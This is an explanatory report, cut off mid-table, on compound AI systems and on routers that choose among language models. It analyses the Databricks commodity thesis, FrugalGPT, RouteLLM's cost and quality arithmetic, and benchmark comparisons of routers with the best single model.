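# Compound AI systems and model routing as an alternative to one frontier model

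## What is a compound AI system, and why did its proponents expect it to win?

A company building a product on a large language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time, can send every request to a single frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models available and usually one of the most expensive. Or it can build a compound AI system, which combines several parts, such as repeated calls to a model, a search through the company's files, a program that tests the answer, and a cheaper model for easy requests. Relying on one model takes little engineering, and the product improves whenever the model's developer releases a better version. A compound system takes more work and can fail in more places, but its proponents expect better answers, tighter control or lower bills to justify the extra work.

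A call is one exchange with a model, in which software sends a text, called the prompt, and receives a text back. Providers bill calls by the token, a fragment that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and they usually charge more for the tokens a model produces than for those it receives. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs one cent. A system that collects 32 such answers before choosing one costs 32 cents, not counting the prompts.

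The most common compound system is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of documents for the passages most relevant to the user's question. It then adds them to the prompt and asks the model to answer from them, without changing the model itself.

Prices differ widely between models, partly because some developers give their models away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their frontier models but don't release the weights, which are the models' trained parameters. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run them. Publishing the weights doesn't make a model fully open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the required information.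 In September 2026, Mozilla placed the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price. It estimated the lag at a little over four months.

### The 2024 argument

The term "compound AI system" spread from a February 2024 post on the blog of Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defined it as a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", including repeated model calls, search components and outside tools. A model, by contrast, is the statistical object that predicts the next token. The post's eleven authors include Matei Zaharia, co-founder and chief technology officer of Databricks, and Ali Ghodsi, its chief executive. Databricks sells software for storing and analysing corporate data.

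The definition is broad and doesn't require more than one language model. The table of examples published with it includes ChatGPT Plus, because that product's language model could call a web browser, a code interpreter and an image generator. A business that sends all its requests to one provider may therefore already be buying a compound system built by that provider.

Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons to expect systems to keep winning even as models improved. The one they developed furthest is that money spent on engineering a system can bring larger gains than money spent on training a model. Suppose, they wrote, that the best model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and that tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Engineers who instead sample many solutions from the existing model and test each one might reach 80%. They invented these numbers as an illustration,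 and only the idea that sampling and testing raises the score is based on real work, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode.

The jump is plausible because repeated attempts can raise the chance of finding a correct answer. If each attempt at a problem succeeded independently with probability 0.3, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.7^*k*, which is 51% for two attempts, 76% for four and 83% for five. But attempts are not independent in this way, and a model that always solves the same 30% of problems and never the rest gains nothing from trying again. The system also needs a test that can pick out a correct program from the incorrect ones. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, while the extra samples cost money on every request.

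Zaharia later made much the same distinction. In the interview *Business AI in 2026* (2026), he said that AI was most powerful where an automatic check exists. His example was speeding up the low-level code for matrix multiplication: software can time each version and run the tests, so the model may make thousands of suggestions and only one has to be better. He thought it was still hard for AI to work diligently through a long task with nobody checking. The case for spending on system design rather than on a better model is therefore strongest where results are easy to check, as with a contest problem that comes with tests, and weaker for work such as a marketing strategy, which has none.

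The other three reasons are less quantitative. First, a model's knowledge is fixed when it is trained, so an application that needs this morning's stock levels has to fetch them from elsewhere. Second, a model trained on all of a company's files could reproduce the salary list for anyone who asks, whereas a retrieval system can check which documents a user may open before it searches. Third, compound systems give developers more control. Training can influence a model's behaviour but can hardly guarantee that it will avoid a given output, while a filter placed after the model can block that output. Retrieved sources also let readers check a claim. Zaharia and colleagues conceded that such combinations bring their own security risks.

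Their last reason was that applications have different cost and speed requirements. Suggesting code while a programmer types has to be quick and cheap, so GitHub Copilot used small, carefully tuned models for it. Someone who would gladly pay a few dollars for a correct legal opinion cannot spend that much on a single model call, which costs a few cents, so a developer has to build a system that uses the larger budget to produce a better answer. The same reasoning led them to routers, programs that decide which model will answer a request before any model has answered it, and to FrugalGPT, an early research system that divides requests among cheaper and more expensive models.

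Compound systems are also hard to design and tune. A developer with 100 milliseconds to answer a question must decide how to divide them between the search and the model, along with dozens of other decisions. Engineers can train a neural network from end to end because they can use calculus to work out how to adjust each parameter, but a search engine or a code interpreter in the middle of the chain breaks the calculation. Proponents offered DSPy as a solution, an academic framework that tunes the instructions and worked examples for each step to raise the finished system's score. Researchers outside Databricks held similar views. *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*, by Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues, called compound systems essential for complex tasks but current ones wasteful, partly because developers bind an application's logic too tightly to the details of how each component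 runs.

### What the early cases tested

Zaharia and colleagues supported the argument with results that were new at the time. Those results are now dated, since much stronger models have replaced the ones involved, but they show the kind of evidence the idea was first based on.

Google's AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate programs for a single contest problem, ran them, filtered and grouped them, and scored those that remained. It matched the 85th percentile of human contestants. Microsoft's Medprompt used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to answer medical exam questions. For each question, it looked up similar questions with known answers, put them in the prompt with reasoning GPT-4 had written for them, and had the model produce and judge up to 11 solutions. Zaharia and colleagues reported a 9% gain over GPT-4's ordinary accuracy, enough to outperform specialised medical models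 that used simpler prompts.

The most instructive case is Google's Gemini on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of school and university subjects. Google sampled 32 answers to each question, all with written reasoning. If enough of them agreed, the software returned the majority choice; if not, it used an answer given without written reasoning. This procedure scored 90.04%, 6.3 points more than the 83.7% the same model scored with an ordinary prompt containing five worked examples. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with the same kind of prompt, so Gemini trailed it by 2.7 points when each model had one call per question and led by 3.6 when Gemini had 32 calls to GPT-4's one. Zaharia and colleagues noted that people questioned the comparison, and they were right to, because a system that beats a bare model may owe its lead to the extra calls. A fair comparison would give the rival model an equal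 budget.

All 32 of those calls went to Gemini, and Medprompt called only GPT-4. AlphaCode 2 used several models, but Google gave each a fixed job, such as writing programs or scoring them, and the system did not choose between competing general-purpose models. These cases are therefore good evidence for building systems but not for using many models, although people who cite the post often conflate the two.

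It helps to separate three claims that tend to travel under the same name:

- A system beats a single model call. The cases above support this for tasks where software can test answers or where agreement among samples is a useful sign of correctness.
- Several different models beat the best one. This requires that the models fail on different requests, and that the system can tell which model to trust on which request. Calling one model 32 times tests neither condition.
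- The frontier model becomes an interchangeable part. This is a claim about markets as much as about software: a buyer could replace one provider's best model with another's, or with an open-weight model, and lose little.

A company can accept that systems beat single calls and reject everything else on the list. It could build an elaborate system of search, sampling and testing that sends every call to one provider's most expensive model. Some proponents went further. Jared Quincy Davis, who co-wrote the 2024 post and was by then chief executive of Foundry, argued in TWIML AI's *Infrastructure Scaling and Compound AI Systems with Jared Quincy Davis* (2025) that "networks of networks", often built from diverse models, could simultaneously be faster, more accurate and cheaper than a single model. The 2024 cases cannot support this claim about many models.

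### Databricks and the commodity thesis

Databricks also built product plans around the argument. The 2024 post listed the company's AI Gateway among the tools for choosing models and its Inference Tables among the tools for monitoring them. Ion Stoica, another co-founder, expected complex AI applications to develop like ordinary software, according to Sequoia Capital's *Databricks Founder Ion Stoica*. Engineers would break large problems into smaller ones and use specialised models that they could improve separately. In his account, cost becomes critical only after an application has proved its value and begins to grow.

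Databricks had also built a general model, DBRX, which it released after buying Mosaic, known for its early open models. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Why the Frontier Ecosystem must be Open*, recorded in June 2026, Zaharia said the company stopped because many others were going to release general models and a large part of the recipe was simply to spend more on computing. Databricks chose instead to build systems from outside models and customised components, starting with Genie, an agent (a program in which a model works through a task step by step and calls tools) that answers questions about a company's data.

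Over the same period, Ghodsi moved from an engineering argument to an economic one. "It's a commodity now to have AI that has general knowledge," he told a conference in December 2025, in connection with a Databricks product for building agents on a company's private data (Fortune, 2025). Buyers choose a commodity on price because one supplier's version is as good as another's, but a company's private data remains scarce because only that company holds it. Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported his view that fierce competition pushes the developers of general models towards low margins, and that the money lies in applications where agents do specific work, such as drug discovery or financial research.

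By June 2026, Ghodsi was putting it more bluntly. "We don't need AI to get smarter. It just is lacking context," he said in the Bloomberg Technology interview *Databricks CEO* (2026). As evidence, he said he had asked audiences twenty or thirty times for a show of hands on whether frontier models were smarter than most of the people they worked with, and about 90% said yes. The next day, in *Databricks CEO on Unifying Data & AI Agents* (2026), he called AI without context useless.

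Half of this is hard to dispute, because a model can't work out from general ability alone what a customer agreed with the sales team on Tuesday. The other half does not follow. An audience's opinion of its colleagues is weak evidence about what models can do, and context and ability work together, since a better model gets more out of the same documents. Five months earlier, in *Business AI in 2026*, Zaharia had described a counterexample called OfficeQA, a Databricks test made up of questions about a set of US Treasury documents. The questions need no advanced mathematics or financial expertise. The best agents of the time had all the documents, but were only reliable enough to answer 30 to 40% of the questions correctly.

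In the same interview, Zaharia said that models had not improved much over the previous year and were in some sense slowing down. His assessment did not hold up. Mozilla reads data from the evaluator METR as showing that the length of tasks closed models can handle has been doubling every five and a half months. By June, Zaharia himself was citing smarter base models as a reason companies would find models easier to customise.

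Ghodsi's better evidence that models are interchangeable is how quickly the leading one changes. In *Ali Ghodsi on AI model competition*, he recalled that GPT-4 could dominate for about six months, and that people later said a frontier model lasted a quarter. He now put it at a month. If that is right, a company that ties its software to one provider will spend much of its time behind. But a company could move to the new leader every month and still use only one model at a time, so rapid turnover is a reason to make switching easy but little evidence about whether to combine models.

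Ghodsi also said in *Ali Ghodsi on AI cost management* that company leaders were "freaking out" about their AI bills. In *Ali Ghodsi on AI model costs*, he described the choice between a proprietary model and a Chinese open model as one between paying $30 million and paying $1 million. That gap is a strong reason to try the cheaper model, but it would be strange in a commodity market, where buyers who saw the two as equivalent would not keep paying thirty times more for one. Either many customers have not yet tested the cheaper model, or they get something from the expensive one that they are willing to pay for.

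Zaharia's examples on Latent Space were narrower and therefore more persuasive. Databricks processes large volumes of PDF and Word files. Sending page images to a frontier model uses many tokens and still produces some errors, so a team trained a specialised model to convert a page into structured data. Zaharia said it was "probably like 100X cheaper" than the frontier models, and better. He gave this estimate in conversation, with no published test behind it, but the logic is sound for any task that is narrow, frequent and easy to specify. He also said that in Databricks' records of its own programmers' work, some models did better in one programming language and some in another. This suggests that different models have different strengths, though the evidence comes from one company's code.

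### What Databricks stands to gain

Unity Gateway, the successor to the 2024 AI Gateway, is the product that ties these views together. A gateway gives access to many models through one connection and handles billing and access rules. In *Unity Gateway is Generally Available*, Nasi, Leone and colleagues promoted it on cost, control and choice. It connects to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and to open-weight models such as Kimi and GLM, attributes spending to teams and users, enforces hard caps, and screens for personal data. They reported that more than a quadrillion tokens had passed through it in a year. Its satisfied customers include Naveen Rao, a co-author of the 2024 post who now runs his own company.

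Since August 2026 the gateway has also included a test version of Smart Routing, a router for coding tasks. Mathur, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway* that it got better results than any single model on Databricks' internal tasks, at 65% of the cost per task of Anthropic's Opus 5. Databricks was testing its own product on its own benchmark. The researchers also acknowledged that benchmark tasks are clearly described, while real programmers tend to start with a vague complaint and change the subject later. In November Databricks (2026) limited the feature to subagents, which receive their instructions from another agent.

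Databricks thus has a commercial interest in the thesis. It no longer competes to build the best general model. It sells companies data storage, agents that work on that data, and a gateway for accessing models. It gains when the frontier models its customers must buy alongside its products become cheap and easy to replace. If one provider's model pulled far ahead and stayed there, that provider would have more bargaining power with every Databricks customer.

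Several of the arguments for the thesis hold regardless of this interest. A trained model lacks this morning's data and cannot by itself enforce who may read which file. The evidence that sampling and checking answers improves on a single call came from Google and Microsoft, and Google at least had good reason to credit the model rather than the system around it. The claim that frontier models are becoming interchangeable has no such backing. It rests on Ghodsi's reading of the market, on savings that Databricks measured itself, and on the assumption that companies have little use for more intelligence than they can already buy.

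## How does a router choose a model, and how much can it save?

Databricks' Smart Routing can save money only if it can tell which requests a cheaper model will handle well. A router has to judge this before any model answers. A cascade tries a cheap model first, checks the answer, and calls a more expensive model only if the answer looks unreliable. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) showed that a router needs an accurate forecast of how well each model will do on a request, while a cascade needs an accurate way to grade answers. If those estimates are poor, neither method helps much, even with a wide range of models to choose from.

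### A cascade: FrugalGPT

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) describe the best-known early cascade in *FrugalGPT*. They trained a small language model to read a question and its answer and score the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. An optimiser then chose three of twelve commercial models, their order, and the minimum score for accepting an answer at each step, while keeping the average cost per request within a budget.

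One of their tests was to say whether a financial headline implied that the price of gold was going up, going down, staying flat or none of these. The cascade first called GPT-J, a small open model whose input price was 1/150 of GPT-4's. If the answer scored above 0.96, the cascade returned it. Otherwise it called a second cheap model, J1-Large, and accepted any answer that scored above 0.37. Only the remaining headlines went to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheap model was right.

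When Chen and colleagues required only the same accuracy as the best single model, the saving on headlines rose to 98.3%. It was 73.3% on a legal task, identifying sentences that overrule an earlier case, and 59.2% on reading comprehension. The well-known 98% figure comes from a narrow task with four possible answers. The scorer also needs training on labelled examples, and the cascade works well only if later requests resemble them.

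In a cascade, the operator pays for the cheap call even when the request also needs the expensive one. If the cheap call costs a hundredth as much, it adds only 1% to the cost of that request. The delay is harder to avoid, because on difficult requests the user waits for the first answer, the check and then the second answer.

### How RouteLLM works

The router in *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the extra wait by calling only one model per request, either a strong one or a weak one. In the main experiments, the strong model was a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and the weak one was Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral.

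Their training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The researchers started with 80,000 votes and had 65,000 left, covering 64 models, after setting some aside for validation and dropping very short prompts. Sixty-four models make 2,016 pairs, so the average pair had only about 32 votes, far too few to learn when one specific model, such as GPT-4, beats another, such as Mixtral.

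They dealt with this by sorting the models into ten tiers by Arena rating. The top two tiers, which included several versions of GPT-4 as well as Claude 1 and Mistral Medium, counted as strong. The third tier, which included Mixtral, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, counted as weak. Any vote between a strong model and a weak one could then serve as evidence about strong models in general. The researchers kept the prompt and result from each vote but discarded the answers, since a router has no answers to look at when it chooses a model.

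From these votes they trained a predictor that estimates, for a prompt *q*, the probability that the strong model's answer would win. A threshold α, between 0 and 1, turns the estimate into a choice:

- if P(strong wins | *q*) ≥ α, send *q* to the strong model;
- if P(strong wins | *q*) < α, send *q* to the weak model.

Raising α sends more requests to the weak model and lowers the bill. An operator can choose what share of requests should go to the strong model and set α to produce that share. The predicted probabilities then don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the prompts in roughly the right order.

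To measure quality, Ong and colleagues used the performance gap recovered, the share of the difference between the two models that the router wins back:

performance gap recovered = (router's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model 80 and the router 70, the router has recovered half the gap between the two models. A router that sends every request to the strong model recovers the whole gap but saves nothing, so this measure means little without the share of requests that went to the strong model. The natural baseline is a router that chooses at random, which recovers about half the gap if it sends half the requests to the strong model.

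### Inside the predictor

The researchers built four predictors. The most successful on open-ended questions used matrix factorization, a technique from recommendation systems. A film recommender, for example, estimates how much a viewer will like a film by combining a list of numbers for the viewer with a list for the film. The predictor does the same with prompts in place of viewers and models in place of films.

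First, an embedding model from OpenAI converts the prompt into a vector *x*, a long list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. The router also holds a vector *v* for each model, which it learns from the votes. A matrix *W* and an offset *b* convert the prompt's vector to the same length as the model's. The router multiplies the two vectors entry by entry (the symbol is ⊙) and takes a weighted sum, with weights *w*, to get a single score for model *M* on prompt *q*:

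δ(*M*, *q*) = *w* · (*v* ⊙ (*Wx* + *b*))

It does this for the strong and the weak model and converts the difference into a probability:

P(strong wins | *q*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = δ(strong, *q*) − δ(weak, *q*)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. With α at 0.8, the router would send the prompt to the weak model in the first two cases and to the strong model in the third. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *w* and the models' vectors until the formula makes the recorded votes as probable as possible.

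For a fixed pair of models, the calculation simplifies to a weighted sum of the numbers in the prompt's vector, passed through the last formula. The router identifies the kinds of prompt on which strong models have tended to win, without solving the problem itself.

The other three predictors estimate the same probability in different ways. Similarity-weighted ranking recalculates the strong and weak models' ratings for each request, giving more weight to votes on similar prompts. The BERT classifier is a small text-reading network trained to output the probability directly. The causal LLM classifier is a much larger model, Llama 3 8B, trained to produce the likely verdict as its next token.

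### Results on three tests

Ong and colleagues tested the routers on MT Bench, 160 open-ended questions graded by a language model; MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from the Gemini comparison; and GSM8K, school mathematics problems. The table gives the share of requests that had to go to GPT-4, so lower is better. Each figure for a trained router is the best result among the four routers.

| Test | Gap recovered | Random router | Arena votes only | With added labelled data |
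|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 50% | 49.0% | 25.3% | 13.4% |
| MT Bench | 80% | 78.1% | 59.0% | 31.3% |
| MMLU | 50% | 50.1% | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| MMLU | 80% | 79.9% | 76.9% | 70.3% |
| GSM8K | 50% | 50.0% | 53.6% | 33.6% |
| GSM8K | 80% | 80.1% | 82.1% | 63.3% |

Routers trained only on Arena votes clearly beat random routing only on MT Bench, where the BERT classifier still did worse than random. On MMLU the routers were close to random, and on GSM8K all four were slightly worse than random on average. The researchers attributed this to exam questions being different from what people type into a chat site. To check, they found the most similar training prompt for every test question. The average similarity was 0.61 for MT Bench, 0.48 for MMLU and 0.49 for GSM8K.

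Extra labels helped a lot. For MMLU, the researchers added about 1,500 questions from the exam's validation set and recorded which of the two models answered each correctly. These made up less than 2% of the training data, yet with them the share of calls that had to go to GPT-4 to close half the gap fell from 45% to 35%. For the other two tests, GPT-4 judged about 120,000 pairs of answers, one from GPT-4 and one from Mixtral, at a total cost of around $700. Since a language model also grades MT Bench, the router may have partly learned which answers such graders score highly. That can't fully explain the gains, because the same labels also improved results on GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong.

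The table slightly overstates how well the method works, because no single router is the best on every row. Matrix factorization did best on MT Bench with the extra data, but the causal LLM classifier did best on GSM8K, and the researchers had no clear explanation for these differences. A company would have to pick one router, ideally after testing it on a sample of its own requests.

They also tested the routers, without retraining them, on two new pairs of models that were not in the training data. With Claude 3 Opus as the strong model and Claude 3 Sonnet as the weak one, matrix factorization recovered 80% of the gap on MT Bench while sending 36% of calls to Opus, compared with 72% for a random router. With Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, similarity-weighted ranking needed to send 29% of calls to the 70B model, compared with 76% for a random router.

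A router that works with new model pairs is useful to anyone who changes models often, although the researchers tested this only on MT Bench. Because the routers work equally well for pairs they weren't trained on, they have probably learned to recognise prompts that are hard for weak models in general, not the particular strengths of GPT-4 or Mixtral. A router can save money by recognising these prompts, but that isn't enough to outperform the best single model.

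### What the saving amounts to

Ong and colleagues estimated GPT-4's price from an average prompt of 95 tokens at $10 per million and an average answer of 264 tokens at $30 per million. That comes to about $24.70 per million tokens overall. Mixtral cost $0.24. If 13.4% of calls go to GPT-4, the blended price is

0.134 × $24.70 + 0.866 × $0.24 ≈ $3.52 per million tokens,

which is 86% less than GPT-4 alone, or about a seventh of the price. The calculation assumes that requests to both models are equally long. If harder prompts get longer answers, GPT-4's share of the tokens will be higher than 13.4% and the saving smaller. Running the router adds almost nothing: the matrix factorization version cost $3.32 per million requests, while GPT-4 would charge nearly $8,900 to answer them.

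The paper reports a saving of 3.66 times for this case, not seven. The table's caption describes this as a saving over GPT-4, but the researchers calculated it against the random router, which needed 49.03% of calls to recover the same half of the gap, and 49.03 ÷ 13.40 is 3.66. They left out Mixtral's cost because it is so small. The random router is a sensible baseline because it would already cut the price from $24.70 to about $12.23, and only the further drop to $3.52 is due to the trained router's predictions. The 86% saving matters more to a finance department, but 3.66 is a better measure of how good the router is.

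### What "95% of GPT-4 quality" means

In the July 2024 blog post announcing the work, Ong and colleagues reported cost savings of over 85% on MT Bench, 45% on MMLU and 35% on GSM8K compared with using GPT-4 alone, while keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they wrote that routing could cut costs by more than half "without sacrificing response quality".

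On MT Bench, the 95% is a score of 8.8 against GPT-4's 9.3. At 8.8, the router has recovered only half the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4, so Mixtral alone must score about 8.3, which is already 89% of GPT-4's score. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) confirms this, listing 8.30 for Mixtral and 9.32 for GPT-4 Turbo. The router therefore raises quality from 89% to 95% of GPT-4's, at nearly fifteen times the price of using Mixtral alone. A buyer pays an extra $3.28 per million tokens for the first half point and would pay another $21.18 for the second. The router may still be a very good deal, but it doesn't provide GPT-4's quality at a seventh of the price.

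GPT-4's lead was larger on the other two tests. By the same arithmetic, Mixtral scored about 69 to GPT-4's 81 on MMLU and about 64 to GPT-4's 86 on GSM8K. To reach 95% of GPT-4's score, a router had to recover about two-thirds of the gap on MMLU and four-fifths on GSM8K. This is one reason the advertised savings fall from 85% to 45% on MMLU and 35% on GSM8K.

The saving also shrinks on every test as the quality target rises. Recovering 80% of the gap on MT Bench requires sending 31.3% of calls to GPT-4, which more than doubles the blended price to $7.90. That is 68% below the price of GPT-4 alone, but the advantage over a random router falls from 3.66 times to 2.49 times. On MMLU, the saving at this level is only 29%, compared with 20% for a random router. A company that needs nearly all of the strong model's quality on exam-like questions would gain little from this router.

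### What has replaced the two-model design

Both models date from late 2023, and much better ones have since replaced them. At 2024 prices, GPT-4 cost about a hundred times as much as Mixtral 8x7B. *HyDRA* (Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap between frontier reasoning models and lightweight ones at 10 to 50 times. The savings depend more on the share of calls sent to the strong model than on the price gap. At a gap of ten times, sending 13.4% of calls to the strong model would still save 78%.

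Routers can now choose among many models. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested routers on a pool of 18. A single threshold isn't enough to choose among many models. A router can instead estimate each model's quality and cost on a request and pick the model with the highest quality − λ × cost, where λ is how much quality the operator will give up to save a dollar. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that a rule of this kind, with ties broken at random, is the best possible for a given budget if the estimates are right.

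*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys ways to make those estimates. Some routers group past requests into clusters and record how well each model does on each cluster, so an operator can add a new model by testing it on the clusters. Others use reinforcement learning to adjust their choices based on the quality and cost of the results. More sophisticated methods have not reliably done better, and most of those compared in *LLMRouterBench* (2026) performed about equally well.

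HyDRA is Microsoft's router for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, where it replaced a classifier that chose between a strong and a weak model. A small text model scores each request on how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use it requires. A configuration file lists every available model's scores on the same four abilities. HyDRA adds up each model's shortfalls, without letting a surplus in one ability offset a shortfall in another, and picks the cheapest model whose total shortfall is acceptable. Engineers can add a model by editing the file.

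HyDRA doesn't repeat its model selection at every turn of a conversation, because switching models forfeits the 90% discount that providers give on text their servers have recently processed. Garg and colleagues estimate that routing costs 7 to 20% less than sending all these requests to the flagship model, a far smaller saving than RouteLLM's best benchmark figure.

For long coding tasks, the opening request may give little indication of difficulty, because the same bug report can describe a typo or a fault that runs through several modules. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore delays the choice between a weak and a strong model until the weak one has worked for a few turns, opening files and running tests. A trained predictor then uses the record of those turns to estimate whether the weak model will succeed. If the estimate is too low, the strong model starts again from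 the original request, since earlier work suggested that seeing the weak model's reasoning would lead it to repeat the same mistakes. The method is partly a router and partly a cascade, because it judges work in progress before there is a final answer. The paper scores the trade-off between success and cost on a scale where 0 is no better than mixing the two models in proportion to cost and 1 is the strong model's success rate at the weak model's cost. The method reached 0.78 with one pair of models, 15 points above a version that used only the request.

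Other routers control how much a single model reasons. Many recent models can either answer at once or first write out a long chain of reasoning, which uses more tokens. For each request, *DART* (2026) decides whether the model should reason at length and how many tokens it may use. This gives a company some of the savings of routing between a weak and a strong model, without buying from a second provider.

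## Does routing among many models beat the best single model?

RouteLLM compares its routers mainly with one that chooses models at random, which is easy to beat. A random router scores the average of all the models in its pool, so a few poor models lower its score. A harder baseline is to use the best single model, the one with the highest average score on a test, for every request. A company can identify that model by testing the candidates once, without building anything. The upper limit is the oracle, an imaginary router that uses the test results to send each question to a model that answered it correctly, if one did. The oracle's lead over the best single model depends on complementarity, the degree to which different models succeed on different questions.

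In this invented example, the router has learned that model B is good at maths and model C at programming, and it sends everything else to model A.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maths | right | right | wrong | B, right | right |
| 2. Maths | right | wrong | wrong | B, wrong | right |
| 3. Programming | wrong | wrong | right | C, right | right |
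| 4. Programming | right | right | wrong | C, wrong | right |
| 5. History | right | wrong | right | A, right | right |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

This router scores 3, above the 2.7 a random router would average but below model A's 4. A router's score is the best model's score, plus the questions it gets right only because it switched to another model, minus the questions it gets wrong only because it switched. Here, switching fixes the answer to question 3 but loses the right answers to questions 2 and 4, so the score is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. As the best model improves, there are fewer wrong answers to fix by switching and more right answers to lose.

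### What LLMRouterBench found

A group centred on the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory ran this comparison in *LLMRouterBench*, published in January 2026. They collected about 400,000 scored answers from 33 models on 21 datasets and tested ten routing methods. In one part, routers chose among 20 small open models of similar size, and cost didn't count. In the other, they chose among 13 large models with very different prices, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several Chinese open-weight models. The researchers trained the routers on 70% of the questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits.

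GPT-5 was the best single model in the second part. The table shows each method at its most accurate published setting, with its cost as a share of GPT-5's.

| Method | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (commercial) | 49.7% | 77% |
| Random router | 53.5% | 42% |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | 15% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5 for everything | 66.0% | 100% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | 89% |
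| GraphRouter | 67.8% | 120% |
| Avengers-Pro | 68.6% | 98% |
| Best model for each dataset | 69.2% | 101% |
| Oracle | 85.7% | 18% |

Avengers-Pro is one of the routers that rely on clusters of past questions, and it uses 64 clusters. Its lead of 2.6 points, 68.6 to 66.0, is the relative gain of "up to 4%" that the paper reports. At a cheaper setting, it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Each figure comes from the setting that turned out best on the test questions, but an operator has to choose a setting beforehand. Five of the developers of Avengers-Pro also worked on the benchmark.

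About 70% of Avengers-Pro's average lead comes from one dataset, SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks. GPT-5 solved only 17% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35%, as did Avengers-Pro with cost ignored. Avengers-Pro did slightly worse than GPT-5 on seven of the ten datasets. Assigning each dataset to the model that did best on it would have beaten every router in the test.

The newest models still complement each other in this way. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on an index of many benchmarks maintained by the research group Epoch AI, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak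 at software engineering. A company can exploit such differences with a fixed rule, such as giving programmers one model and analysts another. A learned router is worth adding only if it finds differences between models within each kind of work, or if requests for different kinds of work arrive mixed together.

OpenRouter's automatic router did worst, with accuracy 24.7% below GPT-5's. It had no score on a test of tool use, but leaving that test out for GPT-5 as well barely changes the gap. The comparison is uneven because OpenRouter chose from its own, larger pool, which the researchers couldn't configure and which included many older models. The result therefore describes the product as sold in December 2025 and is only weak evidence about its method. Still, GPT-5 was in that pool, so the router could have closed the gap by sending every request to GPT-5. It may favour cheaper models to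 save money. 潘, in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a Chinese digest of reporting by The Information, says the router picks a cheap Google model about a third of the time and GPT-5.5 about a tenth of the time.

Routers have beaten the best single model before. The router in *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) chose among eleven models from 2023 and scored 84.3% at a third of the cost of GPT-4, the best single model, which scored 81.2%. Its margin over GPT-4 was again about three points, and most of the gap to the oracle, which scored 94.5%, remained.

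### Why routers fall so far short of the oracle

*LLMRouterBench* attributes much of the shortfall to questions that only one or a few models get right. In the part with 20 small models, no more than three models correctly answered each of 410 test questions, about 12% of the total. Two of the best routers scored 24.6% and 23.2% on these questions. Picking a model at random would score at most 15%, so the routers had learned something, but they missed most of the available right answers.

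Even a router that knew each model's exact chance of being right would miss many of the questions that only one model answers correctly. Suppose that on a certain kind of question model A is right 70% of the time and model C 20%. The router's best choice is always A, so it misses the questions that only C gets right. The oracle gets those questions right too, because it chooses after seeing the answers.

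The oracle's score also includes lucky guesses. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. If 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. Real models do better than guessing, and they share many mistakes, but the effect helps explain why the best small model scored 59% on GPQA and the oracle scored 97%. No router can learn to predict which model will guess correctly, so routing can't close the whole gap.

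Adding models helps little for similar reasons. A new model raises the oracle's score only on questions that every existing model fails, and each addition leaves fewer of those. It also gives the router another model it could wrongly choose. RouteLLM, restricted to GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, came within a point of the router that could choose from all 13 models. The researchers found that a small pool of the strongest models could give a higher oracle score than a larger random pool.

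### When there is little to gain

In *Routeability Before Routing*, Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check whether a benchmark leaves room for routing to help before they compare routers on it. Their Routeability Audit Protocol mainly measures how far the oracle is ahead of the best single model and how many models tie for the best score on each question, since the choice of model hardly matters when most of them tie. They applied the protocol to 66 models on four benchmarks, using a simple router that predicts every model's score from the prompt's embedding.

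| Benchmark | Best single model | Oracle's lead | Models tied for best (median question) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 72.2 | 20.0 | 36% | +8.1% |
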